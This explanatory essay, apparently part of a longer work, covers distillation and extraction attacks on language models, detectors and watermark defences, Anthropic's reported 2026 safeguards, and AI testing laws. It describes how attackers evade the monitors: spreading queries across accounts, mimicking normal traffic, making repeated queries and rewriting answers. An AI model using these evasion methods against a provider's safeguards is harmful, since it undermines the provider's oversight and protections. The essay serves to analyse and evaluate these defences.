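A schoolchild might ask a language model to "explain step by step how to find the area of a triangle with sides 5, 12 and 13", but so might a rival company that wants worked solutions to train its own model. A filter that reads only this request cannot tell which of them sent it. If one customer sends 40,000 such problems in a week, day and night, homework becomes an unlikely explanation. Anthropic reported that the prompts in the campaigns it alleged in February 2026 differed from normal use in volume, structure and focus.

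An attacker can make such patterns harder to see by spreading queries across many accounts. The accounts that Anthropic identified averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could reach through legitimate use. The provider therefore has to combine evidence from accounts that seem unrelated.

An attacker may be able to extract a small model in too few queries for a monitor to find a pattern. Recovering the toy filter's weights takes four queries, and Tramèr and colleagues needed only 41 on average for their logistic regression models. A monitor that needs 50 queries to detect extraction would usually raise the alarm after the copy was finished.

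For larger models, a provider can look for patterns in the queries, make the answers less useful for training, hide a signal in the answers that a copy might inherit, or query a suspect model for signs that it is a copy.

### Patterns in the queries

PRADA, which Juuti, Szyller and colleagues published in 2019, monitors the queries from one account. It measures how far each new query is from the most similar earlier one that the model put in the same class. For ordinary users, the distances roughly follow a bell curve. An attacker who generates queries by a rule, such as changing every picture by the same small step, tends to produce distances that cluster. PRADA raises an alarm when the distances depart too far from the bell curve.

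Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, instead examine a window of traffic that may mix queries from many customers. They convert each query into a list of numbers, so that queries with similar meanings get similar lists. They then compare the window with past traffic that the provider believes to be legitimate, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

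MMD² = (average similarity within the window) + (average similarity within past traffic) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

The result is close to 0 if both sets contain the same mix of queries. As a simple example, let two queries have a similarity of 1 if they are about the same topic and 0 otherwise. MMD² is then the sum of the squared differences between the topics' shares. If past traffic is 50% writing, 30% programming and 20% maths, and an attacker's queries are 20%, 30% and 50%, the score is

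0.3² + 0² + 0.3² = 0.18

Mixing in legitimate queries lowers the score quickly. If the attacker sends a share ρ of the queries in a window, every difference is multiplied by ρ and the score by ρ². The score is 0.0018 at a 10% share and 0.00045 at 5%. In windows of 1,500 queries, chance alone gives the score a standard deviation of about 0.0009, so a 10% share is barely detectable and a 5% share can't be distinguished from noise.

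The detector sets its alarm threshold by comparing batches of legitimate queries with each other and taking the value that only 5% of these comparisons exceed, so the provider needs no examples of attacks. Liu, Guo and Dong tested the detector on 14 pairings of extraction queries with normal ones, in windows of 1,500 queries, and adapted PRADA to the same task.

| Attacker's share of the window | Windows flagged by MMD | Windows flagged by PRADA |
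|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 0.3% | 7.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 18.9% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 25.4% |
| 25% | 100% | 58.2% |
| 50% | 100% | 66.3% |
| 100% | 100% | 77.8% |

The comparison is a little unfair to PRADA, which is designed to monitor a single account. At the 5% share, another adapted method caught more attack windows than MMD (70.5%), but it also flagged 14.2% of legitimate windows.

The detector would probably do worse on real traffic. It did worst when the extraction queries resembled the service's normal inputs, and a careful attacker would try to imitate those inputs. The legitimate windows also came from the same collections as the queries used for calibration, whereas a real service's traffic changes when exams approach or a new product brings in different customers.

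### Altering the answers

Antidistillation sampling, which Savani, Trockman and colleagues published in 2025, tries to spoil the answers as training material. A language model normally picks each token at random, according to a probability p(t) for every candidate t. The defence uses a small stand-in for the attacker's student to estimate how much each candidate would harm a student that learned from it. With h(t) for the estimated harm, the new probabilities are

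p′(t) ∝ p(t) · e^(λ·h(t))

The number λ sets the strength of the defence, and λ = 0 leaves the answers unchanged. Suppose the next word could be "so", with a 60% probability and no estimated harm, or "hence", with a 40% probability and an estimated harm of 2. With λ = 0.5, the weights become 0.6 and 0.4 × e ≈ 1.09, so the model picks "hence" 64% of the time.

A reader would hardly notice that change, but thousands of such changes can make the model's reasoning worse. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) reports that the method lowers the student's accuracy by about 40%, but also lowers the teacher's own accuracy by 20%. Other defences retrain the teacher to give answers that are harder to learn from, or rewrite its reasoning before the customer sees it.

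### Looking for traces in a suspect model

A provider can also hide a statistical mark in its answers, in the hope that any student trained on them will inherit it. For example, a secret key might select a quarter of the vocabulary at each position, and the model might use the selected words slightly more often than it otherwise would. The provider later counts such words in text from a suspect model. If 27% of 10,000 words are on the secret list, where an unmarked model should reach 25%, then

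z = (0.27 − 0.25) / √(0.25 × 0.75 / 10,000) ≈ 4.6

Chance would produce such a high count only about once in 500,000 tests, provided that each word is an independent draw.

Lineage probes don't need a watermark. The provider asks its own model and the suspect model the same questions and counts how often their answers match. But two good models agree on many questions because both are right, as Jagielski and colleagues' surrogates did on images of house numbers, so matching answers don't prove copying.

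Neither method can prevent a model from being copied, but either might help prove in a dispute that it was. In principle, a mark could also reveal copying by a developer who bought other people's conversations and never sent the provider a query.

### Six attacks and ten defences

Most of these defences had been hard to compare, because researchers tested them with different models, questions and budgets. In October 2026, Liu and Dong returned to the subject with a larger team in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They tested six attacks and ten defences on a common benchmark, but tried each defence against only two or three of the attacks.

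The researchers compared the attacks using Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, as the target and an 8-billion-weight Llama as the student. For most tests of defences, they used Alibaba's 72-billion-weight Qwen2.5 as the target and a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 as the student. The attacker could see only text and usually had 1,000 queries. The researchers also tried four of the attacks with 100 and 10,000 queries.

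They measured the student's accuracy on six public tests of knowledge, common sense and maths. They measured fidelity by comparing the student's and target's answers to 3,000 new prompts, using a score that is about 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones. They also recorded how often the student repeated itself. With 1,000 queries, the attacks produced students with accuracies of 55.8% to 61.1%. The student with the highest fidelity score, 0.349, was not the most accurate, and one of the most accurate students scored only 0.073 for fidelity.

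The table covers nine of the ten defences. The first attack, SeqKD, trains a student model directly on the target's answers to ready-made questions. SODA adds a second round of training that teaches the student to prefer the target's answers to its own. QEDKS generates many of its questions during the attack, including follow-ups to earlier answers.

| Defence | Measure | SeqKD | SODA | QEDKS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
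| Antidistillation sampling | Change in student's accuracy, points | −0.8 | +0.6 | −3.5 |
| DOGe (retrained teacher) | Same | −1.1 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| Trace Rewriting | Same | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| MMD | Attack batches flagged | 0% | – | 100% |
| SEAT | Same | 5% | – | 100% |
| PRADA | Same | 5% | – | 0% |
| ADFP (hidden mark) | p-value without mark → with mark | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 0.92 → 0.88 |
| Radioactivity (hidden mark) | Same | 0.36 → 0.32 | 0.03 → 0.18 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ → 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
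| DuFFin (lineage probe) | Agreement with target | 25% | 25% | 47% |

No defence worked against every attack. Altering the answers reduced the student model's accuracy by more than about one point in only one of the nine combinations, and in two the student did slightly better than without the defence.

MMD caught every batch of generated questions but none of the ready-made ones, 80% of which came from real users' conversations with chatbots. Each batch contained only 50 queries, compared with 1,500 in the June experiments, so the detector had much less data. Larger batches would not entirely solve the problem, because the score approaches 0 as the attacker's mix of queries approaches that of normal traffic. MMD and SEAT raised no false alarms, but Liu and colleagues tested them on only four legitimate batches, and that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 53%.

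The hidden marks did even worse. A small p-value should mean that the student has inherited the mark. Radioactivity gave 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ for a student whose training answers contained no mark, so a provider could have presented seemingly very strong evidence of a mark that wasn't there. That student had learned from the target's answers, but the same error could presumably implicate a developer who had copied nothing. The tenth defence, a hidden mark called GINSEW, gave signals of around 10⁻²⁰ or less with or without the mark.

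DuFFin put 508 exam questions to the three students and to four models that had not learned from the target's answers. It ranked the student higher in only two of the 12 pairs of a student and one of these other models, while guessing would average six. Another 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 agreed with the target most often, at 70.5%. That model was a questionable control because the same company made it as part of the same family, but without it DuFFin would still have ranked only two of nine pairs correctly.

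The researchers also tested an attacker who rewrites the answers by machine before training a student model on them. For Radioactivity, rewriting raised the student's p-value from 0.31 to 0.53 or 0.80, depending on the method. This suggests a fainter mark, although 0.31 was already too high to count as evidence. Rewriting also made the student a worse copy, cutting its fidelity from 0.377 to 0.173 or 0.088.

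Some of these failures may reflect how little the students had learned. With 1,000 examples in groups of 32, SeqKD adjusts its student's weights only about 31 times. QEDKS makes about 125 adjustments, at ten times the learning rate. Without a defence, the SeqKD student's fidelity was −0.019, so its answers resembled the target's no more than unrelated text would. A student that has hardly changed can't have picked up a mark. Liu and colleagues attribute the differences between attacks to how each one gathers and uses the answers, but the amount of training could explain part of them.

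The query budgets were also far smaller than the millions of exchanges alleged in 2026. The SeqKD student's accuracy was 60.7% with 100 queries and 60.5% with 10,000, and the tables do not give its accuracy before training. The benchmark is good evidence that a result against one attack may not carry over to another, but weaker evidence of how these defences would fare against a large campaign.

### What "broken" means

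Libon and colleagues argue that nobody can say whether such a defence works without first describing the attacker. Their description has three parts:

- the query budget Q, the total number of queries the attacker can make
- the data budget D, the number of different prompts the attacker has
- the interface P, which covers what a customer can send or set, what the provider does to the answers, and what it returns

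The red team that made ten attempts with each of 20 advertisements had a D of 20 and a Q of 200. Papers on altered answers had nearly always assumed that Q equals D, meaning that the attacker sends each prompt once and trains on the answer. Libon and colleagues kept the teacher, student and 5,231 maths problems from the original tests of antidistillation sampling, but changed the assumptions. They considered five strengths of the defence, all weak enough for the teacher to keep at least 70% accuracy.

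| Attacker | Effect on the student |
|---|---|
| One query per prompt, answers used as received | Accuracy falls by about 40% |
| Same queries, but the attacker processes the answers before training | Much of the loss disappears, and the student beats the untrained model at all five strengths |
| At least two queries per prompt on average | Almost none of the loss remains at the three weakest strengths |
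| Same, with one extra input option that some providers offer | About 5 points better again, and close to full recovery at all five strengths with larger budgets |

The defence was the same in every row. Changing Q alone could turn a loss of 40% into one of a few per cent.

Libon and colleagues reasonably give the attacker more queries, because altered answers are more often wrong and honest customers have to ask again too. If the teacher answered every problem correctly 70% of the time, a customer would need 1/0.7, or about 1.4, queries on average for each correct answer. For 5,231 problems, that comes to roughly 7,500 queries, and a provider that allows customers that many can't assume an attacker will stop at 5,231. A stronger defence requires more retries, which justifies a larger budget. With budgets set this way, the student recovered almost completely at the higher defence strengths.

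Libon and colleagues tested one defence, on small models and one set of maths problems, and did not look for the strongest possible attack. Their results also leave the defence some value, because an attacker who needs twice as many queries pays twice as much and sends more queries for a detector to flag. But a provider that relied on the original 40% figure would repeat the mistake that adaptive attacks had already exposed in defences against evasion.

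### Anthropic's claims of October 2026

On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claimed that, according to "early evidence", new methods had reduced the amount of Claude's reasoning text that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, which is the same reduction. Anthropic also reported a false positive rate below 0.1% and called its safeguards "roughly as robust" as those that stop Claude from helping to build biological weapons.

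The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* divides the measures into three groups. The first restricts what customers can do with records of Claude's reasoning. Developers receive these records encrypted and send them back with the next message so that Claude can continue its work. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the service now checks that the earlier conversation has not changed. This check applies to every account for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, but only to accounts created since 31 August 2026 for four other models. On some models, a record also works only for the account that produced it or for linked accounts.

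The second measure is a two-stage classifier that looks for attempts to extract the reasoning. The third consists of account bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* adds that Anthropic links accounts through signs such as similar wording, payment methods and the timing of requests, and sometimes bans them within two hours of a campaign starting.

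Anthropic measured these figures itself, and KultureGeek points out that they don't come from an independent audit. Internal and external teams tested the classifiers, and Anthropic says it fixed the weaknesses they found. None of the press reports gives the results of those tests or mentions an outsider who checked the 90 to 99% figure or the false positive rate. They also don't state whether the 0.1% is a share of requests, conversations or accounts.

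Even a careful measurement could miss some extraction, because Anthropic can count only what it recognises. If some distillers have learned to look like ordinary customers, the measured amount falls even though they are still collecting data. Others may have moved to another provider. The figure also covers only reasoning, but student models can learn something from final answers and summaries too.

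The remainder could still be large. The same reduction applied to the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba would leave 1.5 to 15 million. But miscounting alone would be unlikely to produce a fall of this size, so it is reasonable to believe that the measures made extracting Claude's reasoning considerably harder, even if the exact percentage is wrong.

### When half the alarms are false

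When extraction is rare, a detector with a false positive rate of only 0.1% can still raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests, of which 10,000 are extraction queries, and the detector catches 90% of these. It would correctly flag 9,000 requests and wrongly flag 9,990.

| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Legitimate | 9,990,000 | 9,990 |
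| Total | 10,000,000 | 18,990 |

Only 47% of the flagged requests are extraction. In general, if π is the share of requests that are extraction, t the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

π·t / ( π·t + (1 − π)·f )

If only 1,000 of the 10 million requests were extraction, the share of flags that are correct would fall to 8%. If instead the detector's false positive rate were 0.01%, that share would rise to 90%.

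A provider can do better by judging accounts instead of single requests. Among 100 requests from an honest customer, there is a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, but less than a one in ten million chance of five or more. An account used only for extraction would trigger about 90 alarms. However, these odds hold only if false alarms are independent. A teacher who spends all day asking for worked solutions to maths problems may trigger the same false alarm repeatedly, making the account look more suspicious each time.

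Judging traffic in windows can flag legitimate requests and miss extraction that is spread out. Ten million requests fill about 6,700 windows of 1,500. If all the extraction falls into seven of them, the June detector should catch all seven, but at its 0.3% false alarm rate it would also flag about 20 legitimate windows, containing 30,000 requests. If the extraction is spread evenly, each window contains only one or two extraction requests, far below the 5% share at which the detector missed two windows in five.

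### The cost to everyone else

A provider has to keep and compare people's queries to find patterns across accounts. The queries may include medical questions and unpublished work, and nearly all of them come from people who are not extracting anything. Linking accounts through payment details and wording is even more intrusive. Tying a reasoning record to one account does help privacy, because a stranger with a leaked transcript can no longer get at the private information in the reasoning.

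The restrictions also burden honest developers. Programs that shorten long conversations or change the available tools partway through can now produce errors. A developer can choose to let such requests through without the earlier reasoning, but Anthropic recommends this only as a stopgap, because Claude may then use many more tokens. According to KultureGeek, Anthropic has also charged since 24 September for some requests that its filters block, if it estimates the filter's error rate to be below 0.1%. At exactly 0.1%, the provider in the example would charge for 9,990 legitimate requests that received no answer. The Tribune reports that Anthropic also turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic.

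Altering answers affects the most people. If one request in a thousand is extraction, a provider that alters every answer gives worse answers to 999 honest requests to spoil one training example. It could alter only the answers to flagged requests, but in the example more than half of those would go to honest customers, who might never learn why the model had become less reliable. Customers may not even know that such defences exist. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as evidence that the service silently added invented tool descriptions to some sessions.

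Monitoring is likely to harm independent researchers more than most customers, because their work resembles extraction. An auditor who sends 3,000 systematically chosen messages may look more suspicious than a distiller who takes questions from real conversations. The provider could exempt auditors who register their accounts, but registered auditors would lose the advantage of looking like ordinary customers.

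## What laws and standards require to be tested

The main laws on AI testing impose duties that vary widely, and they cover systems that help decide who gets a loan or a job, as well as the most capable general-purpose models. They don't cover spam filters, so the toy filter's owner could skip every test described so far without breaking them.

| Rule | Who is bound | From | Attacks on the model | Outputs | Code | Documents |
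|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Measures against them, but no set test | Yes, for accuracy | Not mentioned | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | 2 August 2025 | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes |
| US guidance SR 26-2 | Strictly nobody; meant mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets | 17 April 2026 | No | Yes, against real outcomes | Partly | Yes |
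| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies that use automated hiring tools | 5 July 2023 (enforcement) | No | Yes, by group | No | Published summary |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large developers of frontier models | 1 January 2028 (audits) | No | No | No | Yes |

### High-risk systems in the European Union

High-risk systems under the AI Act include safety components in products such as medical devices (Annex I) and systems used for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring and credit scoring (Annex III). According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, these systems must be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their "use, outputs or performance". Providers must take measures, "where appropriate", against data poisoning, "adversarial examples or model evasion" and "confidentiality attacks".

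The article therefore covers evasion by name, but extraction only indirectly. Copying a model doesn't alter its use, outputs or performance, so extraction is covered only if it counts as a confidentiality attack. Security specialists would usually class it as one, but the article doesn't define the term.

Article 15 doesn't set a perturbation limit ε, a number of queries or an acceptable attack success rate. It leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Article 9 does require providers to test high-risk systems before release, against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, to ensure they meet the act's requirements. A provider would find it hard to defend having done no tests, but might be able to defend having tested only against a weak attacker.

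Ordinary robustness tests would not replace tests against attacks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes adversarial changes to a model's inputs from natural ones, such as a shift in the data. Article 15 of the Act also covers faults and attacks in separate paragraphs.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I. Systems on the market or in service by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 regardless. Some products can meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements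 through the Cyber Resilience Act, a general EU law on digital products, if the maker's declaration of conformity covers those requirements.

For most Annex III purposes, including credit scoring, providers assess their own compliance. Someone auditing under Article 15 would compare the accuracy stated in the instructions for use with test results, then look for evidence that the measures against each relevant attack are effective. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance checklist, counts robustness test reports as evidence, but this is an interpretation, not law. Under Article 74, a national authority can demand source code only when tests and documents have proved insufficient.

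### The most capable general-purpose models

Article 55 is the only one of these rules that expressly requires adversarial testing, and the Omnibus did not postpone it. It requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, carry out and document adversarial testing, and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattacks. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

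The tests must cover systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large-scale cyberattacks. A jailbreak that produced weapons instructions would clearly count, but a prompt injection that made a shopping assistant buy the wrong item probably wouldn't, however often it worked.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote for the Commission and published in July 2025, adds some detail. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to run thorough model evaluations, normally with independent outside evaluators. They must also state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including outside groups and insiders, and check that security through external reviews and red-teaming. Most of these security measures protect the stored weights, but distillation doesn't require access to them, so a company could probably follow the measures closely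 and still lose capabilities through campaigns like those alleged in 2026.

Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused. The European Union's Omnibus describes such codes as having "limited legal effect", and signing one does not create a presumption that the company complies with the act. Providers may still rely on a code that the Commission has found adequate. An auditor under Article 55 would read the evaluation reports to see what the testers attacked, how much access they had, how much effort they made, and what the provider did about the results.

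### Models in American banks

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) replaced SR 11-7, a 2011 guidance letter that had been the standard US reference on testing bank models. The two other main federal bank supervisors issued the same text. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

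A validator following SR 26-2 would examine three things. Conceptual soundness covers the model's design, assumptions, data and construction, which is where a code review would fit. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what later happened, such as predicted defaults with actual ones. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when customers or markets change. The guidance also applies to purchased models and acknowledges that a vendor may withhold the code, in which case a bank can still compare outputs with outcomes.

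Outcomes analysis is a poor way to detect evasion. Suppose a bank makes 10,000 loans with a predicted default rate of 4%. It should expect 400 defaults, with a standard deviation of about 20 if the defaults are independent. If 30 of the borrowers had fooled the model and none of them repaid, the expected total would rise to about 429, only 1.5 standard deviations above the forecast. The bank might well attribute the excess to chance, and it would see the defaults only months after paying out the money. It also can't check its rejections this way, because it never finds out whether those applicants would have repaid.

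SR 26-2 doesn't mention adversarial testing. It also excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", although banks should still have suitable controls for them. At the same time, the OCC, which supervises national banks, used its *Model Risk Management* (2026) to withdraw its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models and to announce that the agencies would soon ask for comments on how banks use AI.

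### Hiring tools in New York City

Local Law 144 requires an output audit and nothing else. An employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and a summary of the results is public. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, as well as combinations of the two. Each rate is then compared with the highest:

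impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 60 of 200 men and 40 of 200 women, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. Under a common rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a possible sign of discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish the 0.67 and keep using the tool without breaking that law.

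The auditor doesn't need access to the code, and the audit doesn't have to establish whether the tool picks good candidates or whether a candidate could fool it by adding certain words to a CV. The law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, so an employer that decides its tool plays a smaller part can skip the audit.

### Frontier developers in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which became law in July 2026, requires annual independent audits of companies that have over $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The audit requirement is new in the United States. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), neither California nor New York requires independent audits of frontier developers.

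From 2028, each of these companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The framework must describe how the company assesses dangerous capabilities, uses outside testers and secures unreleased weights. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with these duties, including its own framework, and examines its internal controls. The auditor may see all material reasonably needed for the audit, but the company can require the auditor to read it on company premises and take no copies. The company must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit.

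The auditor has no stated duty to attack the model, send it queries or read its code. The auditor can check that the steps promised in a framework took place, whether those are a red-team exercise before every release or only a review by senior staff.

The Illinois law hardly addresses extraction. Its clause on model weights covers theft or tampering, not copying a model through queries. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. New York has the same deadline, while California allows 15 days (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Theft of weights counts as such an incident in its own right only if it leads to death or bodily injury, so distillation through fake accounts would normally go unreported.

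### A credit model with a clean code review

Suppose a lender trains a model to predict which applicants will repay a loan. Reviewers inspect the code and configuration and find nothing wrong, but nobody tries to attack the model. Although the program computes every score correctly, a broker who submits applications for many clients notices that approvals become much more common once an applicant claims two years in the same job, and starts rounding shorter periods up to two years.

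| Requirement | Does the lender meet it? |
|---|---|
| Article 15: appropriate, declared accuracy | Not on this evidence; somebody has to measure it on real applications |
| Article 15: resilience to errors and faults | Partly, since reviewers can check how the program handles them |
| Article 15: measures against evasion and confidentiality attacks | Probably not |
| Article 55 and the Code of Practice | Not applicable, since this is not a general-purpose model |
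| SR 26-2: conceptual soundness | Partly; the code is sound, but the assumptions and data need separate checks |
| SR 26-2: outcomes analysis and monitoring | Not on this evidence |
| Local Law 144 | Not applicable to loans |
| SB 315 | Not applicable, since this is not a frontier model |

In the EU, the lender could hardly argue that the model is not high-risk. Annex III, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, and the law firm William Fry reads the Commission's guidelines as covering such systems whatever other functions they have. But the entry makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud, so it does not bring them under Article 15, even though people actively try to fool them.

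The lender might reply that the act requires measures against attacks on the model only "where appropriate", and that they aren't needed here because it verifies every applicant's employment. That could be a good answer, and the act doesn't require the defence to be inside the model. But without a test, the lender has no evidence that these checks would stop the broker. It would also need to consider extraction, since anyone with a good copy of the model could try out false applications on it in private.

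Article 15 will not apply to the lender's model before December 2027, and may not apply afterwards if the model is in service by then. This exemption ends if the system's design changes significantly, but it is unclear from the amended article and the recital explaining it whether retraining counts as such a change. If it doesn't, the lender could keep replacing the model's weights without losing the exemption.

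A large American bank with the same model could go further and follow SR 26-2 in full, validating the design, comparing predictions with repayments every quarter and monitoring for changes, without ever testing the model on deceptive inputs. Neither the guidance nor the other American rules in the table would give the bank a reason to run such a test.

### Audits without standards, and tests that go out of date

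The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* warns that audits without clear standards can do harm by giving false assurance. A company gets credit for the audit, and people stop looking for the problems it missed. The paper recommends settling who conducts an audit, what it covers, what it is for and which standards apply.

One of its examples is the privacy assessments that the US Federal Trade Commission has required in settlements with companies. These measure a company against its own goals instead of an outside standard. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although courts ruled against some of its services during the same period.

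SB 315 has a similar weakness, since each developer writes the framework its auditor will use. A developer that makes modest promises could therefore receive a better report than one that promises a demanding red-team exercise and falls short. But the law has safeguards that a voluntary assessment lacks. It prescribes the topics, forbids financial ties between auditor and developer, and prohibits materially false statements about compliance. It also tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", though these are far less settled for frontier models than for company accounts.

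Even an independent audit may not lead to changes. Facebook's 2020 civil rights audit was led by outsiders and sharply critical, but nothing obliged the company to act on it, and its chief operating officer said it would not make every change the auditors recommended. Local Law 144 sets a clearer standard, with a formula that any auditor can apply, but it doesn't require the employer to act on a bad result.

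The usual objection to fixed standards, that a test written into law soon becomes obsolete, is stronger for tests that someone is trying to beat, as AutoAttack's limits and Volkswagen's emissions software both suggest. It is weaker for tests that don't involve an adversary. For example, an impact ratio of 0.67 means the same now as it did in 2023. Standards also take time to write, as the EU found when it had to postpone its high-risk rules.

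A law can set a standard for testing without a fixed list of attacks. Article 55 already refers to the state of the art, so the tests it requires should change as attacks improve. A law could also specify what testers must report, such as the attacker's access, the number of attempts and the number of successes, and let testers choose the attacks. SB 315 does a little of this by requiring auditors to describe their methods. Unless a developer redacts that description, readers will at least be able to see whether anyone attacked the model.
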